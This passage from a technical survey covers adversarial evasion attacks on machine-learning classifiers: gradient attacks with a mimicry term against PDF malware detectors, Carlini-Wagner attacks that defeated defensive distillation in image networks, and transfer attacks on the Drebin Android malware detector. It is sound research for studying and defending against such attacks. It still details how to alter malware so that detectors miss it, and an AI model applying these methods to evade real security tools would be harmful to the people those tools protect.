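| 0 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.62 | 7.4 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0.79 | 9.8 |
| 7 | −1.3 | 0.90 | 11.1 |
| 8 | −1.8 | 0.96 | 11.3 |
| 9 | −2.3 | 0.99 | 10.8 |
| 10 | −2.8 | 0.997 | 9.9 |

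The attacker's best choice is to add eight keywords. Each keyword lowers utility by 1 and passing the detector raises it by 20, so a keyword is worth adding only if it raises the chance of passing by more than five percentage points. The eighth raises it by about six points and the ninth by two and a half. Compared with the best choice, expected utility is 3.9 lower if the attacker stops at five keywords, where the file first crosses the expected threshold, and 1.3 lower if the attacker uses a budget of ten.

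That ranking depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.1, five keywords already give a 99.9% chance of passing and the highest available utility, 15.0, so the minimum-cost attack is right. With a standard deviation of 5, no single keyword can raise the chance by more than about four percentage points, so the attacker should send the file unchanged.

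Changing a file does seem to burden real malware authors, although the burden varies. *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on provable guarantees for malware detectors, uses edit distance, the number of elementary edits between two files, as a rough measure of the attacker's effort. Many attacks make a series of small edits that preserve what the program does, so a greater distance means more work and gives the attacker a reason to limit the edits. The paper also mentions attacks that make millions of such edits, each of which must take almost no effort. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues identifies a different drawback, that a larger PDF takes longer to transmit, which lowers the infection rate.

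A limit, d_max, replaces all these penalties with two: zero for changes within the limit and infinity for changes beyond it. This is crude, but the designer doesn't have to estimate the penalty for adding each keyword, and can repeat the test at several limits. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) applied the same form to Flash files. Its attacker minimises a surrogate model's score by adding at most k structural elements and program calls to a file, and removes nothing that the malware needs.

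### What a stricter threshold costs the defender

A stricter threshold causes more false alarms, because legitimate files with scores between the new threshold and the old one now count as malicious. In the example, moving the threshold from 0 to −0.5 affects only legitimate files that score in that narrow range. To catch the file with ten added keywords, the owner would have to flag every legitimate file that scores −2.8 or more. A large margin therefore helps the attacker, because the owner's simplest countermeasure would cause more false alarms.

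How many false alarms a stricter threshold causes depends on where legitimate files score. PDFrate, a PDF malware detector, gives each file a score from 0 to 1 and uses 0.5 as its default threshold. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) cites its developers' finding that accuracy hardly changed when they moved the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, since most files score close to 0 or 1. On such a detector, a slightly stricter threshold catches malicious files that barely evaded the old one and raises the false alarm rate only a little. Even a small increase can be a burden, though. If a mail provider scans a million legitimate files a day, one extra false alarm per thousand files adds a thousand a day.

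The same paper measured how much a stricter threshold hampers an attack. Its attacker alters a malicious PDF by inserting, deleting and replacing objects at random. After each alteration, the attacker can query the detector to learn whether it accepts the file, and run the file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see whether it still does harm. At the default thresholds, the paper's best method, EvadeHC, found a passing version of each of the 500 malicious files against both PDFrate and Hidost, another detector. The paper then tightened the thresholds and allowed at most 2,500 detector queries per file.

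| Detector | Threshold | Files for which EvadeHC found a passing version |
|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.45 | 100% |
| PDFrate | 0.40 | 68% |
| PDFrate | 0.35 | 35% |
| Hidost | −0.75 (default 0) | 62% |

A rival method that had access to the detector's scores did worse at the strictest settings, with 26% on PDFrate and 50% on Hidost. The paper suggests a stricter threshold as a possible defence that needs further study.

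The experiment tests the threshold argument only indirectly, because EvadeHC attacked each stricter detector from scratch and got feedback from it throughout, so the attacker was already aiming at the new threshold. A direct test would submit files made for the old threshold to the stricter detector. Part of the decline may come from the cap on queries. Still, the figures show that an attacker who changes files at random has difficulty getting each step further past the boundary.

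### Why a low score can mislead

Biggio and colleagues use gradient descent to find the lowest score. The gradient of g shows how quickly the score changes as each feature changes, and the attack repeatedly moves the file a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If the detector is linear, this direction is the same everywhere and leads to the lowest score the budget allows. On other detectors, the descent can end at a file that looks good to the attacker but fails to evade detection, or stop before it crosses the boundary.

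An attacker who cannot inspect the detector has to minimise an estimate of its score, ĝ. In the study, this attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the training data nor the trained parameters. The attacker collects other files of the same kind, submits them to the detector, and trains a surrogate model on the labels it returns. These labels are more useful than the true ones because the surrogate should reproduce the detector's mistakes too. Minimising ĝ then tends to select files that the surrogate scores too low, so they seem more likely to evade the detector than they are.

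The errors are likely to be largest where there is no training data. Training reduces a classifier's mistakes on the training files, so it hardly constrains the score for a combination of keywords that no training file resembles, and that score can take almost any value. Nothing in the attack steers it away from such combinations. If it ends at one, the attacker cannot be confident that the real detector would classify the file as the surrogate does.

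Even an attacker who knows g exactly can get stuck where g is flat. One of the detectors in the study is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved boundary, its score is

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The sum runs over the training files xᵢ. The label yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a legitimate one, αᵢ is a weight learned in training, b is a constant, and γ sets how quickly a training file's influence fades with distance. If γ is 1, a training file at a distance of 3 contributes about 0.0001 of its weight. Far from all training files, the sum and its gradient are therefore practically zero, so g is almost equal to b and the gradient doesn't help the attacker choose a direction.

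Whether this stops the attack depends on the sign of b. If b is negative, the attacker can evade the detector by making the file unlike anything in the training set. If b is positive, the same strategy leads to a plateau where the detector still classifies every file as malicious. Biggio and colleagues illustrate both cases with two-feature samples. When the boundary encloses the malicious samples, the descent moves them outside it. When it encloses the legitimate ones, many malicious samples move far from other malicious samples without reaching the region classified as legitimate.

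Neural networks have a similar problem. The network in the study ends with a sigmoid function, which keeps its output g between 0 and 1, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 and about 0.001 when g is 0.999. As the network becomes more confident that a file is malicious, the gradient becomes less useful to the attacker for finding changes that would lower g.

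### Pulling the file towards legitimate ones

Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the attacker's loss. It rewards files that resemble known legitimate ones:

minimise F(x′) = ĝ(x′) − (λ/n) · Σ exp(−d(x′, xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

This sum runs over n files that the detector labels legitimate. Each file contributes 1 if x′ is identical to it and less the further away x′ is, with the bandwidth h setting how fast the contribution shrinks. Dividing the sum by n gives an estimate of how densely legitimate files are packed around x′, a technique called kernel density estimation. The weight λ sets how much this density counts relative to the score, and with λ = 0 the attacker minimises the score alone. Biggio and colleagues call the term the mimicry component, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic.

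The weight λ has to suit the scale of the score ĝ. One step changes the density term by roughly λ/(nh), so the paper recommends choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of ĝ. In the PDF study, h is 10 and the sum uses only the 50 nearest legitimate files, so nh is 500, and λ is also set to 500.

With these values, a legitimate file at distance d from x′ contributes 10 · exp(−d/10) to the density term. Suppose there is a single such file, at a distance of 10, so it contributes 3.68. Adding keyword A lowers the score by 0.5 but moves x′ one step further from the file, while adding keyword B lowers the score by 0.1 and moves x′ one step closer. Adding A reduces the file's contribution to 3.33, so F falls by 0.15. Adding B increases it to 4.07, so F falls by 0.49. An attacker who uses the mimicry term therefore adds B, even though A lowers the score more.

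With B, the attacker may need more changes to reach the same value of g, so B is worse if only the score matters. Biggio and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the probability of evading the detector and the number of changes. Another drawback, mentioned in their 2014 chapter, is that the term steers the attack away from files that resemble nothing in the training data, even though some of them evade the detector. When few changes are allowed, those may be the only evading files within reach.

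Later attacks mostly omit the term. Severi and Oprea (2021), in *CY 7790, Lecture 5*, suggest that this may be because modern datasets are larger and more evenly spread than the small ones of 2013. Biggio (2022), in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, offers a simpler remedy: starting the search from a sample that already belongs to the target class, so that the descent begins where the classifier gives the wanted label and doesn't have to cross a plateau to get there.

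### The search, step by step

The algorithm is an early use of projected gradient descent against a classifier:

1. Start from the original malicious file.
2. Compute the gradient of F at the current file, which is the gradient of ĝ minus λ times the gradient of the density. Rescale it to length 1.
3. Move the file by a fixed step in the opposite direction.
4. If the file is now outside the budget, move it back to the edge of the permitted region. For PDF files, the permitted region also excludes any file with fewer of some keyword than the original.
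5. Repeat from step 2 until F hardly changes.

The published rule stops the search when the change in F is less than a small positive number, but it omits the absolute value. Read literally, it would end the search after the first step that lowers F, which cannot be the intention.

In a flat region, the rescaling still moves the file the full distance at each iteration, however weak the gradient is. But F barely changes, so the last step stops the algorithm and the attack fails.

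Keyword counts are whole numbers, but a short step along the gradient would change them by fractions, so the attack changes one keyword at a time. It picks the keyword with the largest gradient among those the attacker can change, and skips any change that would raise F.

### A 3 taken for a 7

Biggio and colleagues first show the effect of the mimicry term on images, where it is visible. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell 3s from 7s, then attacked a 3 that the SVM classified correctly. Each image has 784 pixels with grey levels from 0 to 255. The attacker knew the classifier and could change the grey levels by 5,000 in total, which is 2.5% of the change needed to turn an all-black image white. Each step changed them by 10 in total, so the attack ran for 500 steps.

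With λ = 0, the score fell quickly, and the classifier labeled the image a 7 well before the budget ran out. Even the final image looks only faintly like a 7 to a person. The attack had made the image less like the 3s in the training set, which was enough to change the label because there were only two classes. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looks like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

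Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker had no use for mimicry here, since the plain attack already succeeded. The comparison also shows that a sample can get a low score without convincingly resembling a legitimate one. If a person were going to look at the result, neither the score nor the size of the change would measure what the attacker needs.

### Results on PDF files

Before this study, some evidence suggested that nonlinear boundaries protected PDF detectors. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 experiment in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector, an SVM with an RBF kernel. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed the low rate to the detector's nonlinear transformation. Biggio and Roli judge that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. Both helped develop the gradient attack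 published later that year and used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were also vulnerable.

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from a public collection called Contagio and 500 legitimate files from the web. They randomly split the files into equal training and test sets five times and averaged the results. The detectors counted about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. For each limit from 0 to 50 added keywords, the researchers measured the share of malicious files that passed. They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, since a detector could otherwise look secure by flagging more of everything.

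They ran each attack with full knowledge of the detector and again with surrogates trained on 100 files.

| Detector | Minimising the score alone | With the mimicry term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Almost always succeeded with 5 to 10 additions | Succeeded less often |
| SVM with RBF kernel | Succeeded, but needed more additions than on the linear SVM | Succeeded much more often with full knowledge, but not significantly more often with a surrogate |
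| Neural network with one hidden layer | Stalled early on most files | Succeeded much more often, both with full knowledge and with a surrogate |

A linear detector's gradient never changes, so the attack keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches the cap, then moves to the next best one. In most cases the first keyword was /Linearized, which marks files arranged for fast viewing on the web. Each addition lowers the score by the largest possible amount, and any addition made for mimicry lowers it by less, so the mimicry term can only weaken an attack on a known linear detector.

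On the nonlinear detectors, the plain attack often stopped at files that were still classified as malicious. The added term helped by guiding the search where the classifier's score gave no direction. Under the plain attack, the neural network looked much more robust than the SVMs because the search had failed. The same mistake of treating a failed search as robustness recurred in later tests of image classifiers.

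Biggio and colleagues introduced the term partly to protect attackers who have only an estimate of g, since the estimate should be more reliable among legitimate files. The results give this reason limited support. On the RBF detector, the gain appeared when the attacker knew g exactly and so had no estimation error to guard against. According to the 2014 chapter, the gain was not significant when the attacker used a surrogate. The term seems to have helped mainly by getting attacks past flat regions. It also helped surrogate attackers on the neural network, but they faced the same flat regions.

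When both minimised only the score, attackers with a surrogate did only slightly worse than attackers with full knowledge, even though the surrogate was trained on a fifth as many files as the detector. But the conditions were favourable, because the surrogate's 100 training files came from the same two collections as the detector's, and the attacker knew the type of classifier and the exact list of keywords.

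The study's threshold also rests on very little data. Each test half contained roughly 250 legitimate files, and 0.5% of that is about one file. A single unusual document's score could therefore shift the evasion rates, even after averaging over five splits. The finding about linear SVMs is less likely to be affected, because it held for every SVM setting the researchers tried.

None of the results tests the paper's opening argument. The study counts a file as a success if it passes at a fixed threshold, so, as with spam filters, extra margin gains nothing against a known detector. Extra margin could have helped the attacks that used a surrogate, where the attacker misjudges the boundary, but the study did not include a minimum-cost attack for comparison. In his slides, Biggio gives this misjudgment as one of two reasons for seeking high confidence; the other is that the files are harder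 to detect. Researchers later tested how margin affects transfer, including on Android malware.

The most frequently added keywords were /Linearized, /OpenAction, /Comment, /Root and /PageLayout. All occur mainly in legitimate files, and an attacker can easily add them to a malicious one, for example by inserting comments or pages. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues doubt that a detector can rely on a file's structure alone.

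They recommend training detectors to accept only files that closely resemble legitimate ones. An attacker could then no longer evade detection just by making a file unusual. The file would have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible if it must still contain a working exploit. This again causes more false alarms, because the detector also rejects unusual but harmless files. Biggio and Roli add that if an attacker can give a malicious file the same feature values as a legitimate one, no classifier that uses those features can tell the two apart.

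## Image classifiers: the smallest change, with a required margin

While Biggio and colleagues were attacking malware detectors, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at evasion attacks without having an attacker in mind. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they wanted to know whether a neural network gives nearly identical images the same label, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Much of the later work on image classifiers kept that goal.

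### A question about the network

Researchers had assumed that a network which recognises an image will also recognise anything very close to it. A tiny change to the pixels does not turn a car into something else, so it should not change the label either. To test this assumption, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x, scaled its m pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label l, and set this problem:

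minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the change, f(x + r) is the label of the altered image, and ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of the smallest r is the distance from x to the nearest image that the network labels l. The formula leaves out the attacker's gain, any limits on the attacker's knowledge, and any response from a defender.

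Solving it exactly is hard, so they moved the label condition into a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l. They solved the problem for different values of c and kept a solution that the network labeled l. Since c multiplies the distance, the largest c that still works should give the smallest change. The paper's "minimum c" is apparently a slip. The method would be exact for a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex, so the distances are approximate.

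For every image they tried, on every network, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label several unrelated pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, average changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half still got the right label. Biggio and Roli recount that the group had been trying to interpret what deep networks learn, and had expected the label to change only after visible changes to the background or the object.

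Szegedy and colleagues also compared models by the average smallest change. The average was 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, 0.065 for one with two layers of 200 units, and 0.14 for a linear classifier trained to keep its weights very small. The linear classifier mislabelled 20% of ordinary test digits, so a large average change does not by itself mean that a model is good.

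They then tested each model on the images built against the others. Images built against the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time, and images built against the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time. Both networks had labelled all the unaltered images correctly, so the changes caused these errors. Larger random noise caused none, which made the result striking for a study of how networks learn, but it would be a poor success rate for an attacker who cannot inspect the real classifier. Images built against the linear classifier, with changes more than twice as large, fooled the two networks 48% and 47% of the time.

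### Replacing the label with a smooth function

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the goal of the smallest change but compared ways of reaching it. Their attacker knows the whole network and wants a particular wrong label t. Gradient descent can't use the label condition directly because the label is constant within each region of images and jumps at the boundary, so the gradient inside a region is zero. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with a function f(x′) that is zero or less when the altered image x′ has the label t and positive otherwise.

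A network computes a score for each class i, called a logit and written Zᵢ(x). A final step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σ exp(Zⱼ(x))

Some of the seven candidates for f use the probabilities and others use the logits. Carlini and Wagner ran each on 1,000 random cases. The table gives their results on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, using their best or nearly best method for keeping pixel values in range. "Floored at zero" means the function is zero when the expression is negative.

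| Function to minimise | Success | Mean distance of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, floored at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| A smoothed version of the same difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, floored at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
| Negative logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
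| Highest other logit minus the target's, floored at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| A smoothed version of the same difference | 100% | 3.53 |

The low distances in the rows with many failures are misleading because they leave out the images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, the function most often suggested in earlier work, the worst of the seven. In these results, attacks using it never failed, though their changes were about 25% larger than those made with the logit difference. It is also unclear how it differed from the negative logarithm, because cross-entropy is normally the negative logarithm of the target's probability, and the printed formulas for both contain sign errors.

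The plain probabilities fail because they rise unevenly. On a straight line from an original image to its altered version, the target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate, but its probability barely changes at first and then rises steeply near the boundary. With two classes, a target whose logit is 14 behind has a probability of less than one in a million. For functions of this kind, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest successful one. To get the search moving, the attacker has to weight success about a million times as heavily as distance. Once the image leaves its starting point, that weight is far too large, and distance has almost no effect on the search. The attack of Biggio and colleagues had stalled in a similar flat region of the neural network in the PDF study.

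The gradient of the logit difference changes much less along the way, so a single weight can serve for the whole search.

### Weighing distance against success

The problem that Carlini and Wagner solve for Euclidean distance is

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily failure is penalized, as λ does in the penalty method for spam. In Szegedy and colleagues' formula, c multiplied the distance instead, so raising it put more weight on keeping the change small.

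Suppose the target's logit starts 8 behind the highest, and each unit of change closes the gap by 4. The total for a change of size d is then d² + c · max(0, 8 − 4d). With c = 0.5, the total is lowest at d = 1, where the target is still 4 behind, so the attack fails. With c = 1, it is lowest at d = 2, where the target ties for the highest logit. Raising c further does not move the minimum. On a real network, however, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that reduces f fastest, and the search can end at an image further from the original than necessary.

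Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and it always succeeded above 1 but made larger changes. They recommend the smallest c that works. For 70% of the images in their tests, this gave a distance within 5% of the best one found at any c, and for 98% it was within 30%. To find this value, they use a form of binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When they compared functions, they adjusted c 20 times per image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each adjustment.

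With these choices, the attack got the target label on every image they tried. They also built versions that minimise the number of changed pixels or the largest change to any pixel. For Euclidean distance and pixel count, the changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes, changing the lowest-order bit of each pixel was enough to get any label they wanted.

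Rounding can undo changes this small. An image file stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but the search uses continuous values, so the attacker has to round the result. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, but that can push an image that lies almost on the decision boundary back across it. Carlini and Wagner had access to the network, so they could fix this by searching over changes to one pixel at a time after rounding, which always worked in their tests.

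### The confidence parameter

For their final attack, Carlini and Wagner altered the logit difference so that it can go below zero:

f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ)

κ (kappa) is the margin by which the target's logit must exceed every other logit before f stops falling. The table illustrates this with invented logits for a picture of a cat that the attacker wants the network to label "dog".

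| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Dog's lead | f with κ = 0 | f with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 4 | 2 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| First altered version | 6.1 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Second altered version | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Third altered version | 3 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0 | −5 |

With κ = 0, all three altered versions count as complete successes, so the attacker picks the one closest to the original. If that is the first, the network gives "dog" a probability of only 52%. With κ = 5, the first version falls 4.9 short of the required lead. The second meets the requirement, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 99%. The third exceeds the requirement, but its extra lead adds no utility.

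In effect, the attacker solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to Z_t(x′) − max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} ≥ κ

This attack falls between the two kinds used on spam filters and PDF detectors. It fixes the margin and minimizes the distance, whereas Biggio and colleagues fix the distance and maximize the margin. If both searches were perfect, trying every required margin κ would give the same combinations of distance and margin as trying every distance budget, apart from ties.

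A larger margin usually requires a larger change. In the example where each unit of change closes the gap by 4, κ = 0 requires a change of 2, and κ = 5 requires a change of 3.25. The smallest c that works also rises, from 1 to about 1.6.

The right value of κ depends on the network, because logits have no common scale. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change the label it gives any image, but a lead of 5 in the scaled network is equivalent to a lead of 0.05 in the original.

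### The test on defensive distillation

In defensive distillation, the defender trains two networks of the same shape, both with their logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature. The second network's training labels are the first network's output probabilities. The defender then uses the second network without the division, so its logits are about T times larger than usual and its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1.

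Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that distillation cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. They attributed the improvement to a reduction in the gradients that an attacker uses, by a factor of 10³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner took the tiny gradients to mean that the search had broken down. At T = 100, the gradient of the probabilities was usually so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so an attack that relied on it could not find the wrongly labeled images that still existed nearby. In an earlier short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they had scaled the logits back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and obtained the target label on 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels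 on average.

Carlini and Wagner's newer attacks use the logits and, with κ = 0, succeeded on every image. For randomly chosen target labels, the average Euclidean change was 1.76 on an ordinary network and 2.2 on a distilled one for MNIST, and 0.33 and 0.60 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The MNIST figures should not be compared with those in the comparison of functions above, which are about twice as large for nearly the same attack; the paper does not explain why. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 80%, although a change of 0.60 is still only about 1% of the brightness range per pixel value.

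The results at different temperatures are clearer evidence. In the original study, an attack on MNIST succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation between the temperature and the average distance to the nearest altered image. Raising the temperature had stopped one search method from working without moving the boundary much.

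They then also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They built altered digits on an ordinary surrogate network and submitted them to a different network. They first used two ordinary networks as a baseline, each trained on half of the MNIST training data. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly as κ increased from 0, and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, the transfer rate also rose with κ but reached 100% only at κ = 40.

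Two later studies repeated the test on distilled networks. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) found that the Carlini-Wagner attack did best at κ = 40, fooling the distilled network nearly 88% of the time. Their own attack, which also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes, reached nearly 99%. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used 9,000 altered digits for each value of κ. Almost none fooled the distilled network at small values, but nearly 98% did at κ = 50 for an average target label. Both studies found that success falls again if κ is too large, because the attacker can no longer reach the required margin even on the undefended network. The best success rate differed across the three experiments, but transfer required a large margin in all of them.

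An image that fools one network with almost no margin may therefore fail to fool a second, because the second network's boundary is in a slightly different place and the image may fall on either side of it. The model of an uncertain threshold used for the PDF detectors applies here too. An attacker would see a straight-line rise ending at κ = 20 if the lead needed to fool the second network varied between images, with every value in a range ending at 20 equally likely.

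The experiment does not separate the effect of a larger margin from the effect of a larger change to the image. Raising κ increases both, and a larger change might cause more errors in any network. Carlini and Wagner do not report how much the distance grew as κ rose, so it is unknown how much larger the change had to be for reliable transfer in their test. Later work on Android malware detectors looked more closely at why transfer happens.

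It is therefore risky to test a defence only with barely altered images from another model. A test at κ = 0 alone would have made the distilled network look robust, because it resisted most of those images. Carlini and Wagner recommend attacking a defended network directly with a strong attack, then showing that high-confidence images from an undefended network fail to transfer to it. They argue that every robust defence must block transfer, since otherwise an attacker can work on an easier model.

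Defensive distillation in its original form did not recover as a defence. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), two of its inventors accepted that attackers could evade it. They linked this to attacks that transfer from other models and to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker would follow but leaves the inputs that fool the model. They proposed a variant, which *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes as adding a measure of the network's uncertainty and an extra class for altered inputs. These experiments all used networks that are small by present standards, and stronger tests have since replaced them. Carlini and Wagner went on to attack detectors of altered inputs.

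### Any wrong class or a chosen one

Biggio and Roli extend the maximum-confidence attack from two classes to many. Let g_l(x′) be the classifier's score for class l, y the true class and t the class the attacker has chosen. For an attacker who will accept any wrong class, they use

maximise max{g_l(x′) : l ≠ y} − g_y(x′)

and for an attacker who wants class t,

maximise g_t(x′) − max{g_l(x′) : l ≠ t}

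They call the first attack error-generic and the second error-specific. Both have the same limits:

d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The second limit sets a minimum and maximum value for each feature. This keeps pixels within their valid range. The attacker can also keep chosen pixels unchanged, such as those in the background, by setting both limits to the pixel's original value.

Suppose an attacker can turn an image of a cat into either of two images within the budget. The classifier gives the first image scores of 3 for cat, 8 for dog and 2 for fox, and the second 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 6.5 for fox. An attacker who accepts any wrong class chooses the first image, because dog leads cat by 5 there, while fox leads cat by only 1.5 in the second. An attacker who wants "fox" has to choose the second image despite its smaller margin, because fox trails dog by 6 in the first.

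If the scores are logits, the formula for a chosen class is Carlini and Wagner's logit difference with its sign reversed. Likewise, the formula for any wrong class is the version of their function that Chen and colleagues give, with its sign reversed. The remaining difference is that an attacker using κ stops increasing the lead once it is large enough, while Biggio and Roli's attacker keeps increasing it until the budget runs out.

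Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of a humanoid robot, trained to distinguish 28 household objects. One version of the classifier rejected any image whose internal features lay far from those of its training images. This defence worked when only small changes were permitted. When larger changes were allowed, the altered images had internal features indistinguishable from those of the target class, even though a picture of laundry detergent still looked nothing like a cup, for instance. Testing the defence only with the smallest changes that fool an undefended classifier would not have revealed this weakness.

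### The dispute over the smallest change

According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that an attacker should change an image as little as possible comes from the study by Szegedy and colleagues. Later researchers kept this formulation when they turned to security. But Biggio and Roli expect an attacker in that setting to use the whole budget to gain margin, as with PDF detectors.

They also object to reporting the average smallest change, because it doesn't show how far accuracy can fall in the worst case when changes stay below a given size. Running a maximum-confidence attack at a series of budgets gives a curve that does show this. Suppose five images have smallest successful changes of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. The average is 1.8, but an attacker with a budget of 1 succeeds on two of them.

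This is a good reason not to report only the average. The five distances determine the whole curve of success rate against budget, because the attacker succeeds on an image exactly when the budget is at least as large as its smallest successful change. If the attacker knows the classifier and needs only the wrong label, a perfect search for the smallest change and a perfect search for the highest confidence give the same success rate at every budget.

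As further evidence, Biggio and Roli cite Carlini and Wagner's work, in which high-confidence attacks defeated defences that had seemed to withstand minimal changes. For defensive distillation, the transfer test supports Biggio and Roli, but the direct attack does not, because it succeeded on every image with κ = 0, meaning no required margin. Earlier attacks had failed against the distilled network because they optimised a badly chosen function, which can spoil both minimal-change and high-confidence attacks.

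The best defence of the smallest change is that it measures a property of the model and was never meant to describe an attacker. Carlini and Wagner define robustness by how easily one can find a misclassified input close to the original. This allows researchers to compare two networks without guessing what anyone would gain by fooling them. Biggio and Roli accept this use.

The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest change that works, because a better search might find a smaller one. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation raised the average minimum number of features an attacker must modify by about 800% on one network. Carlini and Wagner used a better search on their own MNIST networks and found that distillation raised the average number of changed pixels from 16 to 19.

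## Android malware detectors: success on an unseen model with a program that still works

Carlini and Wagner could inspect the network they attacked, and almost any set of pixel values they computed was a valid image. Malware authors who target Android phones may never see the deployed detector, and their altered app must still install, run and do harm. Two studies of the Drebin detector each addressed one of these difficulties.

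### The Drebin detector

Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built a detector light enough to run on a phone. It uses static analysis, which means it examines an app without running it. It reads the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs, and collects the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components and the system messages it listens for. It also searches the compiled code for calls to restricted functions, the permissions the app actually uses, calls to functions common in malware, and network addresses.

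Every such item is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. The original dataset produced about 545,000 of them. The classifier is a linear SVM, so the discriminant function is a sum of weights:

g(x) = Σ wₛ − t

The sum runs over the features s that the app contains, t is the threshold, and a positive score means malware. In tests on 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, Arp and colleagues detected 94% of the malware with a false positive rate of 1%.

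As with the linear spam filters, an attacker who knew the weights could lower the score by adding features with negative weights. But a function call, unlike a word in a spam email, usually needs other code around it, and that code adds features too.

### The loss on a model the attacker cannot see

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied what determines whether an attack built on one model works on another. Their attacker knows which features the target uses, but does not know its training data or type of classifier and cannot query it. In the PDF study, by contrast, attackers with a surrogate model knew the type of classifier and trained the surrogate on labels from the real detector.

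The attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate, and solves

maximise L̂(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, with limits on individual features

Here L̂ is the surrogate's loss on the true label and ε is the budget. For malware, Demontis and colleagues set L̂(x′) = −ĝ(x′), where ĝ is the surrogate's score. The result is the maximum-confidence attack, carried out on the surrogate.

What the attacker wants is a high loss L on the target. If the change δ is small, or the target's score is close to linear, then

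L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ

where ∇L is the gradient of the target's loss at x. The attacker doesn't know ∇L and follows the surrogate's gradient ∇L̂ instead. With a Euclidean budget and no other limits, the best change under the same approximation uses the whole budget in that direction:

δ = ε · ∇L̂ / ‖∇L̂‖

Substituting this into the formula for the target gives the increase in its loss:

increase in L ≈ ε · (∇L̂ · ∇L) / ‖∇L̂‖ = ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

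θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target would follow ∇L itself, so the cosine would be 1 and the increase ε · ‖∇L‖. This is the most that any attack within the budget can achieve, as far as the linear approximation holds.

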